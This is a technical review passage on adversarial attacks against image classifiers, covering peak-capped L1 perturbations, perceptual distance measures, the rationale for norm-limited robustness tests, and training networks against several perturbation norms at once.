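$$\mathcal{S}(B,c;x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_1 \le B,\;\; \|\delta\|_\infty \le c,\;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^D\}.$$

B is the L1 budget and c is the cap on the change to any one coordinate. At c = 1 the cap has no effect, because no pixel value can change by more than 1. Lowering c only removes allowed perturbations, so a perfect attack could never do better under a tighter cap.

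An attack with an L1 budget of B and a peak limit of c per coordinate must change at least B/c coordinates to use its whole budget. With B = 20, the minimum is 20 coordinates at c = 1 and 1,275 at c = 4/255.

After each step, the attack replaces its proposed perturbation v with the nearest one in the set. Each coordinate of the result is

$$z_i = \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{sign}(v_i)\max(|v_i|-\lambda,\,0),\; \ell_i,\; u_i\big), \qquad \ell_i=\max(-c,-x_i),\quad u_i=\min(c,\,1-x_i).$$

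This is the same shrinking and clipping that EAD uses, except that the amount of shrinkage, λ, is not fixed in advance. If clipping alone brings the total within B, λ is 0. Otherwise, the total falls steadily as λ rises, so bisection finds the λ at which the total equals B.

For example, suppose three pixels have the values 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, and the attack proposes changes of +0.50, −0.30 and +0.10. The budget is 0.5 and the cap is 0.25. The second pixel can fall by only 0.20 before it is black. Clipping therefore gives changes of +0.25, −0.20 and +0.10, whose sizes add up to 0.55. Setting λ to 0.05 brings the total down to 0.5. Only the third pixel's change gets smaller, because the first two proposals still exceed their limits after shrinking.

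| Perturbation | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | L1 | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected without a cap (λ = 0.15) | +0.35 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.72 |
| Projected with a cap of 0.25 (λ = 0.05) | +0.25 | −0.20 | +0.05 | 0.50 | 2.38 |
| Uncapped result, clipped afterwards | +0.25 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.88 |

The last column measures how widely a perturbation spreads its total change:

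$$S_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\|\delta\|_1^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}.$$

The estimate of about 2,000 altered coordinates for EAD on ImageNet comes from this ratio. The ratio is lower when a few large changes make up more of the perturbation.

### How much success the attacks kept

Shirian and colleagues added the peak limit to three L1 attacks. APGD-L1 comes from *Mind the Box*. SLIDE, which Tramèr and Boneh published in 2019, changes only the coordinates with the largest gradients at each step. FMN-L1 searches for the smallest L1 perturbation that causes a misclassification. Each attack ran for 100 steps, and any wrong label counted as a success.

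The targets were six networks without adversarial training, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The main budgets were 4 for the CIFAR datasets and 20 for ImageNet. For each of the 18 combinations of attack and network, the researchers tried caps from 64/255 down to 2/255 and chose the tightest one that kept at least 95% of the uncapped success rate.

The selected cap was at most 32/255, with a median of 8/255. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the median peak change fell by about 80% and effective support nearly tripled. The table gives some of the 18 results.

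| Network | Attack | Selected cap | Success, uncapped | Success, capped | Fall in median peak | Effective support multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | APGD-L1 | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% | 80% | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | SLIDE | 32/255 | 89.3% | 88.1% | 48% | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | APGD-L1 | 2/255 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 97% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | APGD-L1 | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% | 97% | 8.4 |
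| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | FMN-L1 | 8/255 | 89.7% | 88.8% | 84% | 3.4 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | APGD-L1 | 4/255 | 63.5% | 67.3% | 96% | 7.5 |

A linear model shows when a cap should be cheap. The best capped perturbation changes the B/c coordinates with the largest weights by c each, which shifts the output by

$$c\sum_{i=1}^{B/c}|w|_{(i)} \;=\; B \times (\text{the average of the } B/c \text{ largest absolute weights}).$$

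With a cap of 4/255 on ImageNet, the attacker therefore loses only the difference between the average of the 20 largest weights and the average of the 1,275 largest. This difference is small if many coordinates matter about equally.

Spare budget is another possible reason. An attack that now needs more total change still counts as a success at a fixed budget B if it needs less than B. The results at a second, smaller budget fit this explanation. When Shirian and colleagues doubled the budget, the selected cap became tighter in ten of the 18 combinations and stayed the same in the other eight.

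The 95% rule also depends on how well the uncapped attack searched. Against ViT-B/16, APGD-L1 succeeded 63.5% of the time without a cap and 78.75% of the time with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation it found under that cap was also allowed without one, so the uncapped search had missed many successful perturbations. The selected cap of 4/255 kept only 85% of the success rate achieved at 32/255.

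A longer search narrows such gaps. On 700 ImageNet photographs, APGD-L1 did four percentage points better against ResNet-50 with a cap of 64/255 than without one. Keeping the best of five runs reduced the difference to two points. On CIFAR-10, stronger versions of APGD-L1 and FMN-L1 still had about 96% of their uncapped success at the selected cap. The SLIDE results are harder to interpret because the capped runs used the exact projection above, while the uncapped runs used SLIDE's original projection.

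The choice of 95% matters too. Requiring 99% moves the median cap from 8/255 to 32/255.

### Equal totals and clipped perturbations

A capped attack might have a lower peak only because it changes the image less overall. To check this, Shirian and colleagues measured the L1 norm of each successful capped perturbation, then ran the uncapped attack on the same image with that norm as its budget. The table gives median values for the capped perturbation, then for the matching uncapped one.

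| Dataset and attack | Peak change | Effective support |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, APGD-L1 | 0.063 / 0.306 | 90 / 37 |
| CIFAR-10, SLIDE | 0.126 / 0.285 | 55 / 38 |
| ImageNet, APGD-L1 | 0.016 / 0.457 | 1,770 / 215 |
| ImageNet, SLIDE | 0.031 / 0.154 | 981 / 502 |

The matched perturbations without a cap fooled the network at least 97% of the time, so for most of these images the same total change worked with or without a cap on the peak. On ImageNet, the peak under APGD-L1 could be 4 levels on the 0-to-255 scale or more than 100, and an L1 limit does not distinguish between the two perturbations. The comparison leaves out images on which the capped attack failed, and large changes may matter most for those images.

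The clipping control tests whether an attacker could get the same result by making an ordinary L1 perturbation and trimming its peaks. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, APGD-L1 succeeded 92.2% of the time when it applied the cap throughout the attack, but only 46.7% when Shirian and colleagues clipped its finished perturbations. For FMN-L1, the rates were 91.9% and 3.8%. Clipping discards part of the change without moving it elsewhere, as in the last row of the three-pixel example. FMN-L1's success rate probably falls further because it looks for the smallest change that works, so removing even a little of that change can make the attack fail.

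So a large peak in a finished L1 perturbation doesn't show that the attack needed one to succeed. An evaluator who clips or rejects such images at an L∞ limit could badly underestimate how well the same attack works when run within that limit.

### What the cap did to LPIPS

On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Shirian and colleagues used two learned distances, LPIPS and DISTS, to measure how far the successful adversarial images were from their originals. DISTS compares structure and texture. The last column of the table, which is not from the study, gives the fall in L2 distance implied by the growth in effective support if L1 stayed the same. This follows because the L2 norm is the L1 norm divided by the square root of effective support.

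| Attack and cap | Median LPIPS, uncapped | Median LPIPS, capped | Fall in LPIPS | Fall in DISTS | Implied fall in L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1, 4/255 | 0.0155 | 0.0049 | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| SLIDE, 8/255 | 0.0098 | 0.0073 | 26% | 18% | 29% |
| FMN-L1, 8/255 | 0.0041 | 0.0025 | 38% | 33% | 46% |

Both distances also fell when the researchers compared only images for which the attack succeeded both with and without the cap. Halving the caps brought the adversarial images even closer to the originals, but left the success rate 7 to 11 percentage points below the uncapped rate.

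Limiting the peak of L1 perturbations brought the perturbed inputs closer to the originals by these learned measures. L∞ captures information about similarity that L1 misses, which is a reason not to replace an L∞ limit with an L1 limit alone.

The case against the elastic net is weaker. LPIPS fell by roughly as much as L2 should have, so the squared L2 term might capture much of what the cap adds. At a total change of 20, the median effective supports for APGD-L1 on ImageNet imply a squared L2 distance of 1.86 without the cap and 0.23 with it. The elastic-net penalty at β = 0.1 is therefore also lower for the capped perturbation (2.23) than for the uncapped one (3.86).

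Shirian and colleagues did not run EAD, which may benefit less from a cap than the attacks they tested. EAD's L1 term raises the peak, but its squared term limits the largest changes. On CIFAR-10 in 2017, EAD's average peak with the elastic-net rule was 0.097, or 25 levels, which is below a cap of 32/255. On ImageNet, its effective support was about 2,000, compared with 215 for uncapped APGD-L1, but its average peak was 61 levels. The 2017 attacks aimed for specific wrong labels and used different networks, so the comparison is approximate.

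The study used no human observers and does not claim that the capped changes are imperceptible. Sen and colleagues' panda thresholds give a rough idea of what people might see. If APGD-L1 used its full budget of 20 on an ImageNet photograph, the medians imply a 3-norm between about 140 and 240 for the uncapped perturbation and below 40 for the capped one, on the 0-to-255 scale. People first noticed changes to the panda at 3-norms between 188 and 613. The uncapped changes might therefore be just visible and the capped ones probably not, though this estimate applies thresholds from one photograph to smaller photographs of other things.

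The peak alone is also a limited guide. Across all the successful images in the LPIPS experiment, its rank correlation was 0.34 with LPIPS and 0.42 with DISTS. Effective support correlated weakly and positively with both, so a wider spread did not generally go with a smaller learned distance. These correlations pool three attacks and several caps. In the human study by Zhao and colleagues, people picked out four attacks with the same peak limit at very different rates.

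In a companion paper, *Don't Waste the Noise*, Shirian and Vadaei (2026) kept the total change and the caps the same but steered more of the change towards the pixels that most affected the network's answer. Their budget was far larger, at an average of 4 levels per coordinate, or an L1 norm of 48 on CIFAR-10. The caps averaged 12 levels.

Steering raised success against ten robust networks by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points over the best of three comparison attacks, but it made the images worse on every measure the researchers reported. On ImageNet, the average peak rose from 11.5–13.7 levels to 16.9, LPIPS rose from about 0.042 to 0.051, and SSIM fell from about 0.95 to 0.94. Again, among perturbations with nearly the same L1 norm, the more concentrated ones were further from the original in learned distance.

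### Networks trained to resist attack

Sharma and Chen's argument was about an adversarially trained network, and the results of adding a cap vary much more for such networks. Shirian and colleagues tested four of them with APGD-L1 and SLIDE.

| Adversarially trained network | Selected cap, APGD-L1 | Selected cap, SLIDE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1, L2 and L∞ | 64/255 | 64/255 |
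| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ | none | 64/255 |
| ImageNet, trained against L∞ | none | 4/255 |

"None" means that every cap they tried reduced the attack's success by more than 5% of its uncapped level. Some of the other caps barely lowered the peak. For the network trained against all three norms, a cap of 64/255 lowered SLIDE's median peak by only 1%.

The APGD-L1 results for the two L∞-trained networks fit the 2017 MNIST results. An attacker depends more on large changes to a few pixels when the network has learned to withstand small changes to every pixel. But SLIDE succeeded as often with a cap of 4/255 as without one on the same ImageNet network, so this dependence may come partly from the attack. Success rates were also low, and a stronger search could change which cap qualifies. APGD-L1 fooled the L1-trained network on 8.65% of images without a cap and 8.35% with one.

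L1 attacks can usually fool ordinary networks without large peaks, but the evidence does not show that EAD could have fooled Mądry's MNIST network without them.

### Earlier attacks with a peak or visibility limit

Researchers had combined sparse changes with a limit on their size well before 2026. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, began with an attack that changes as few pixels as possible. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it needed a median of two pixels out of 1,024. It sets each chosen pixel to an extreme colour, so the changes are easy to see, even in the paper's opening example, where it altered only 0.04% of the pixels.

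They then added an L∞ limit of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet. They found that some changes were still visible, especially on plain backgrounds such as sky. Their solution was a separate limit for each pixel, based on how much the image varies around it. For colour channel j of pixel i, the new value must be

$$y_{ij} = (1+\lambda_i\sigma_{ij})\,x_{ij}, \qquad |\lambda_i|\le\kappa, \qquad \sigma_{ij}=\sqrt{\min\{\sigma^{(x)}_{ij},\,\sigma^{(y)}_{ij}\}} .$$

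Here σ⁽ˣ⁾ is the standard deviation of the pixel and its left and right neighbours, σ⁽ʸ⁾ is the same for the neighbours above and below, and κ sets the overall strength. At κ = 0.4, a pixel of 0.6 with neighbours of 0.5 on all four sides can change by up to about 14 levels. On plain sky both deviations are zero, so the pixel cannot change. Pixels along a perfectly straight vertical or horizontal edge cannot change either, because one of the two deviations is zero. All three colours of a pixel share one λ, so the attack mostly changes brightness rather than hue.

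Unlike a norm, the local limit depends on where a change falls, and it makes the attack harder. With up to ten pixels to change and no other limit, Croce and Hein's attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 88% to 2.2%. With up to 100 pixels and the local limit, one of their attacks reduced it to 52.4% and the other to 27.6%, but the second attack's changes were more visible. Croce and Hein call the changes made under the local limit "imperceivable", but their evidence is example pictures. They neither asked observers to look for the changes nor computed a perceptual measure.

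*SAIF*, by Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022), splits the perturbation into a mask s, which selects coordinates, and a pattern p, which sets the changes:

$$\max_{s,p}\; \Phi(x+s\odot p,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|s\|_1\le k,\;\; s\in[0,1]^D,\;\; \|p\|_\infty\le\varepsilon ,$$

where Φ is the classifier's loss, y is the correct label and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The attack uses the Frank-Wolfe method, which moves part of the way towards the best extreme point of the allowed set at each step. It therefore never leaves the set and needs no projection.

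On ImageNet, SAIF fooled Inception-v3 on every test image by changing 100 colour values at a peak limit of 255 levels, 200 at a limit of 100, or 3,000 at a limit of 10. Multiplying each count by its limit gives the largest L1 norm each setting allows: 100, 78 and 118 respectively. Imtiaz and colleagues tried only a few values of k, so the true minimums may be lower. Still, cutting the peak limit from 255 levels to 10 hardly changed the total allowance the attack needed, and Shirian and colleagues later found much the same for L1 attacks.

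SparseFool, an L1 attack, shows a similar pattern. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) varied how far SparseFool could move each pixel on 100 ImageNet photographs. Beyond a limit of about 25, larger changes hardly reduced the number of pixels it needed to change. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) replaces the fixed threshold with a smooth penalty that lowers the peak as the attack runs.

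Imtiaz and colleagues also base their claims about appearance on example pictures. They describe images with 600 altered values and no effective peak limit as virtually identical to the originals, whereas Croce and Hein found a few extreme pixels obvious. Sen and colleagues' results favour Croce and Hein, since people noticed 288 scattered red values once they had moved by about 60 levels. Imtiaz and colleagues themselves could see slight changes on plain surfaces, such as a beige couch, with 400 altered values and a limit of 100 levels. Croce and Hein's local limit would have allowed almost no change on those surfaces. At a limit of 10 levels, the changes in SAIF's images are more likely to go unnoticed.

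## What the limit is for, and what training against it protects

The infinity-norm limit can be read as a test with clear rules, which a network passes if its answers stay correct for every image within the limit. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, take this view in their 2019 guide to evaluating defences. They call norm limits "highly limited" as a description of real threats, but consider them useful because they are precise. The perceptual case against the infinity norm rests on the assumption that researchers chose it to describe what people see.

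### What a norm limit can test

A claim that a network is robust means little until its designers say what it is robust to. Without a stated limit, the claim is either untestable or trivial to refute, since an attacker could replace the image with another. A precise limit also helps researchers find rare failures. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas an attack searches for it directly.

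Goodfellow and colleagues had a similar purpose in 2014, according to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow also co-wrote. It describes norm-limited examples as a "toy problem" that was easy to evaluate and whose solution might carry over to harder problems. Evaluation is easy because every image within ε of a labelled photograph gets that photograph's label, so a computer can mark the results without anyone looking at the altered images. Mądry and colleagues relied more on perception in 2017, but they trained and tested for resistance within the limit and claimed nothing beyond it.

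Carlini and colleagues think testing a network within a norm limit is informative mainly when the network fails. They argue that a network that fails will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too, but one that passes may still fail against them. The first claim requires that real attackers can make the same changes, which is true of someone who sends an image file and can set each pixel exactly, but not of someone who puts a sticker on a road sign. It also requires that the correct label stays the same everywhere within the limit.

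If the limit is only a test, some of the perceptual objections matter less. Most people can spot a change of 8/255, but that is fine as long as the photograph still shows the same bird. The limit also excludes rotated dogs and EAD's digits, but a test of this kind doesn't need to include every harmless change.

Two objections remain. The first is that people read some images within the limit differently from the originals, so on those images the test counts a reasonable answer as wrong. Examples include some of Tramèr and colleagues' digits at 0.3 and hundreds of Bartoldson and colleagues' photographs at 8/255. The second is that passing the test may not help with anything else. Gilmer and colleagues write that the best solutions "seem not to generalize to other threat models", and cite Sharma and Chen's attack on Mądry's network. That experiment is better evidence about what training within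 a limit protects against than about human vision.

### Few attackers need an invisible change

Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would have to make changes nobody could detect. They sorted attackers by what each one can submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with an undetectable change | None found |
| A given image with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
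| Anything that does not look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and guards |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Email spam |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Viewers of a pirated boxing match will put up with obvious changes if they can still follow the fight. The stop sign, which researchers often use as a motivating example, is also a poor fit for a limit on perturbations. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which works in any light and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Designers of these cars have to plan for missing signs anyway.

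Printed ballots may come closer to a real case where an attacker's changes must go unnoticed, because an official who saw strange marks could order a count by hand. Kamal and colleagues had such inspection in mind when they asked election experts what they could detect. Even there, the changes only need to escape notice in practice, which is less strict than being indistinguishable from the original side by side.

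Gilmer and colleagues' argument counts against the elastic net as much as against L∞. They point out that even if a norm matched human perception perfectly, a defence against small changes would still lack a strong security motive. A more accurate measure of visual closeness would not make the attacker more realistic.

To show how much a norm limit leaves out, researchers attacked Mądry's MNIST network with visible changes that left the digit readable. One attack altered only background pixels, those more than two steps from any bright pixel, and the network got every attacked digit wrong. Another drew a line across the digit at a random angle, without using the network's weights or training data, and needed a median of six tries to fool the network. The background changes were large under every Lp norm, so a limit loose enough to allow them would also allow images of other digits.

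An attacker can also leave the images unaltered and wait for the network to make an ordinary mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many defences make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered images. Goodfellow disagrees with part of this argument in a separate passage of the same paper. He thinks security depends on whether an attacker can find errors easily and repeat them, and the fast gradient sign method finds such errors in most undefended networks. He suggests weighting accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack by how often attacks are likely to occur.

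### Borji's definition without a limit

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, also argues that attackers have no need to hide. Companies use automatic classifiers because they cannot have a person check millions of images, so often nobody is there to notice a strange one. Borji would drop the distance limit and count an altered image x′ as adversarial whenever

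$$g(x') = g(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \ne g(x),$$

where f(x′) is the network's answer and g is the correct label, as human experts might give it. This definition covers rotation, blur and visible noise, and it leaves out images whose correct label has changed.

It also gives up the main advantage of a norm limit, which is that a computer can check a distance. Working out g(x′) for a new image requires a person or a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they proved that finding an ideal distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Researchers can reasonably assume that particular changes, such as small rotations, keep the label the same, so they can add those changes to a test one at a time.

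Borji also claims that the limit has kept researchers working on kinds of network that may never become robust, and suggests borrowing more features of human vision, such as its reliance on shape and its feedback connections. The essay presents this as a personal view and includes no experiment to test it.

### Training with EAD's examples

In a small experiment in 2017, Chen and colleagues added 9,000 adversarial examples from EAD, from the C&W attack or from both to the MNIST training data, then retrained the network. Both attacks still succeeded every time but needed larger changes. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on L1 and L2 examples together makes a network more resilient.

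Neither attack limits distortion, so the larger distances are the only sign of improvement, and they don't show how well the network would perform under a fixed limit. The added examples also stayed the same throughout training, whereas Mądry and colleagues generated new ones as the network changed.

EAD is too slow for that kind of training, because the training would have to repeat EAD's 9,000 gradient calculations every time the network saw an image. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, say such attacks require too much computation for training. They designed SLIDE as a faster L1 attack of similar strength, and used 20 steps of it per image to train on CIFAR-10.

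### L∞ training and sparse changes

Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks against each of three norms separately and then against all three together. For the combined training, they used either the most damaging of the three adversarial examples for each image or all three. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if no attack succeeded on it.

| Trained against | Unaltered | L∞ at 0.3 | L1 at 10 | L2 at 2 | All three |
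|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| L1 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| All three, most damaging example | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |
| All three, every example | 97.3 | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |

Under L1 attack, the L∞-trained network did no better than an undefended one. This result, from tests with a perturbation budget and several attacks, confirms the practical part of Sharma and Chen's argument. But Tramèr and Boneh think it unfair to call this overfitting, as some researchers had, because the network does what its designers trained it to do.

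The 12.1% depends on using the right attack. SLIDE, which follows gradients, left the L∞-trained network with 66.9% accuracy, while the Pointwise Attack, which uses only the network's predictions, left it with 15.0%. Tramèr and Boneh traced the difference to the network's first layer, where a few strong filters respond only when a pixel is brighter than about 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are black, and brightening one slightly has no effect on these filters, so the gradient doesn't show that a larger change would have a big effect. An L∞ attack limited to 0.3 can't push a black pixel past the threshold.

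Sharma and Chen avoided this problem by building their images on undefended networks. But the Pointwise Attack fooled a network of the same design on most digits with a total change of at most 10, about half the average change in EAD's untargeted digits at κ = 10.

### Why robustness to one norm can rule out another

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that no classifier can resist both kinds of change on a simple artificial dataset. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, one strong feature x₀ and d weak ones:

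$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1).$$

Each weak feature alone barely predicts the label, but their sum can predict it accurately. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sum averages 300 for one label and −300 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100. A classifier that uses the sign of the sum is right 99.9% of the time. An L1 change of 2 moves the sum by at most 2, too little to matter much, but an L∞ change of 0.06 can move it by 600 and reverse the answer. If a classifier uses only the strong feature, x₀, an L∞ change of 0.06 doesn't affect its answer, but an L1 change of 2 can reverse it by turning x₀ from +1 into −1.

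No cleverer classifier can escape this problem at these budgets. Suppose one attacker takes examples labelled +1 and lowers every weak feature by 2η, within an L∞ limit of 2η. The strong feature still looks like that of a +1 example, while the weak features now look like those of a −1 example. A second attacker takes examples labelled −1 and reverses the strong feature, within an L1 limit of 2. The result is exactly the same mixture. A classifier can't tell the two groups apart, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the labels swapped, and therefore

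$$\text{accuracy under the } L_\infty \text{ attack} + \text{accuracy under the } L_1 \text{ attack} = 1.$$

The average is 50%, no better than always answering +1. Better attacks within the same limits can only lower it.

The proof applies to this dataset at these limits, and Tramèr and Boneh warn that real data are much more complicated. On CIFAR-10, they found a milder conflict. With limits of 4/255 for L∞ and about 7.8 for L1, the L∞-trained network scored 71.0% under L∞ attack and 16.4% under L1 attack. The L1-trained network scored 53.4% under L∞ attack and 66.2% under L1 attack. Changing every coordinate by 4/255 gives an L1 norm of 48, far above that network's L1 limit, so its training protected it against changes well outside those used in training.

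Training on the most damaging example for each image gave 61.1% accuracy against both attacks together. If robustness under one norm did not reduce robustness under the other, a single network could have reached 66.2%. Tramèr and Boneh then let an attacker split its budget between the two norms, and accuracy fell only a little further, to 58.0%. Mixing L∞ noise with small rotations lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0% for another CIFAR-10 network and from 83.8% to 62.6% for an MNIST network, although both networks had trained on the two kinds of change.

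These figures also allow the kind of weighing that Goodfellow suggested. The undefended CIFAR-10 network got 95.7% of unaltered images right, compared with 92.0% for the L∞-trained one, and none right under either attack. If a share q of incoming images are attacks within the L∞ limit, the L∞-trained network is more accurate overall when

$$92.0\,(1-q) + 71.0\,q \;>\; 95.7\,(1-q),$$

or when q is above about 5%. If the attackers use L1 changes instead, the figure is about 18%. So the value of L∞ training depends heavily on which changes attackers choose, and they have no reason to choose the ones that the network trained on.

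### Training against three norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh ran a complete attack for each norm and then compared the results. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined the norms at every step. Their method, multi steepest descent, takes the current perturbation, tries one step of each attack and keeps whichever result raises the loss most:

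$$\delta_p^{(t+1)} = \Pi_p\big(\delta^{(t)} + v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big) \;\text{ for } p \in \{1,2,\infty\}, \qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = \arg\max_{\delta_p^{(t+1)}} L\big(x+\delta_p^{(t+1)}\big).$$

Here v_p is the best small step under norm p, and Π_p projects the result back within that norm's limit. So an attack can start with faint changes everywhere and switch to a few strong ones.

On MNIST, with the same three budgets as Tramèr and Boneh, this method scored 58.4% against all attacks together. The better of the two older methods scored 42.1% when Maini and colleagues ran it. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent.

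| Training | Unaltered | L∞ at 0.03 | L2 at 0.5 | L1 at 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| L2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| L1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Most damaging example | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Every example | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

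Compared with L∞ training, multi steepest descent loses about two points of accuracy on unaltered images and three under L∞ attack, but gains 37 under L1 attack. The losses are smaller than one would expect if the conflict on photographs were severe.

The L1-trained network did badly even under L1 attack. It resisted the L1 version of PGD used in training reasonably well, but not attacks that do not use gradients. Croce and Hein argue that the L1 versions of PGD in use at the time were poor attacks, partly because they did not properly account for the [0,1] range of pixel values. They calculate that, within this range, the best single step at an L1 limit of 12 changes on average more than 24 coordinates of an image with random pixel values.

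Steps that change only a few of CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates make slow progress, so APGD-L1 starts by changing a fifth of them and gradually changes fewer. The full version also searches within limits of 36 and 24 before searching within 12. Croce and Hein found that earlier work had overestimated L1 robustness. They used a ten-step version of APGD-L1 to train a network that had the highest L1 robustness known in 2021 at a limit of 12. Training with ordinary L1 PGD failed at that limit.

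### Rankings in 2026

In 2026, Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 networks under all four norms, including one of Maini and colleagues' networks trained against three. The table shows the accuracy of five of these networks under AutoAttack, in percent.

| Trained against | L1 at 12 | L2 at 0.5 | L∞ at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, first in the L∞ ranking | 9.1 | 64.2 | 66.5 |
| L∞, released by Mądry's group | 4.7 | 59.3 | 51.0 |
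| L2, first in the L2 ranking | 43.1 | 77.1 | 44.1 |
| L1, first in the L1 ranking | 52.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 |
| L1, L2 and L∞ (Maini and colleagues) | 41.3 | 58.9 | 35.5 |

The rankings use each network's accuracy over the whole range of budgets. The network that came first under L∞ was 16th under L2, 14th under L1 and 13th under L0.

The best all-round network was trained against L2. It scored higher under every norm in the table than any network trained against all three, and its lowest score, 43.1%, was higher than the lowest score of any of the other 19 networks. The networks differ in age, architecture and training data, so the table doesn't show that L2 is the best norm to train with, only that other choices in building and training a network can matter more than including every norm. An elastic-net limit combines L1 and L2, so training within one might also give broad protection, though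 none of these studies tried it.

The multi-norm network also looks weaker than it did in 2019. Its L2 and L∞ scores are lower than Maini and colleagues reported for any of their three combined methods. Stronger attacks probably explain most of the drop, which is at least seven points. The L∞ budget was also slightly larger this time, but that is unlikely to account for a drop of that size.

Scionis and colleagues tested ten ImageNet networks, all trained against L∞ alone, and found that some also resisted sparse changes. One scored 51.3% at an L∞ limit of 4/255 and 40.9% at an L1 limit of 40, while another scored 29.5% and 1.7%. Three networks from the same group ranked near the top under all four norms. Any conflict between the norms is therefore much weaker in some networks than in others, but the results do not isolate the cause.

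RobustBench would not show these differences in L1 robustness, because its norm-limited leaderboards still cover only L∞ and L2. Research on defences has a similar emphasis. Of the 30 networks in the 2026 comparison, 22 had been trained against L∞ alone and only one against several norms. Scionis and colleagues' benchmark adds L1 and L0 rankings, but it too ranks networks separately for each norm, so it gives no single score for a network's robustness to an attacker who can choose among the norms.
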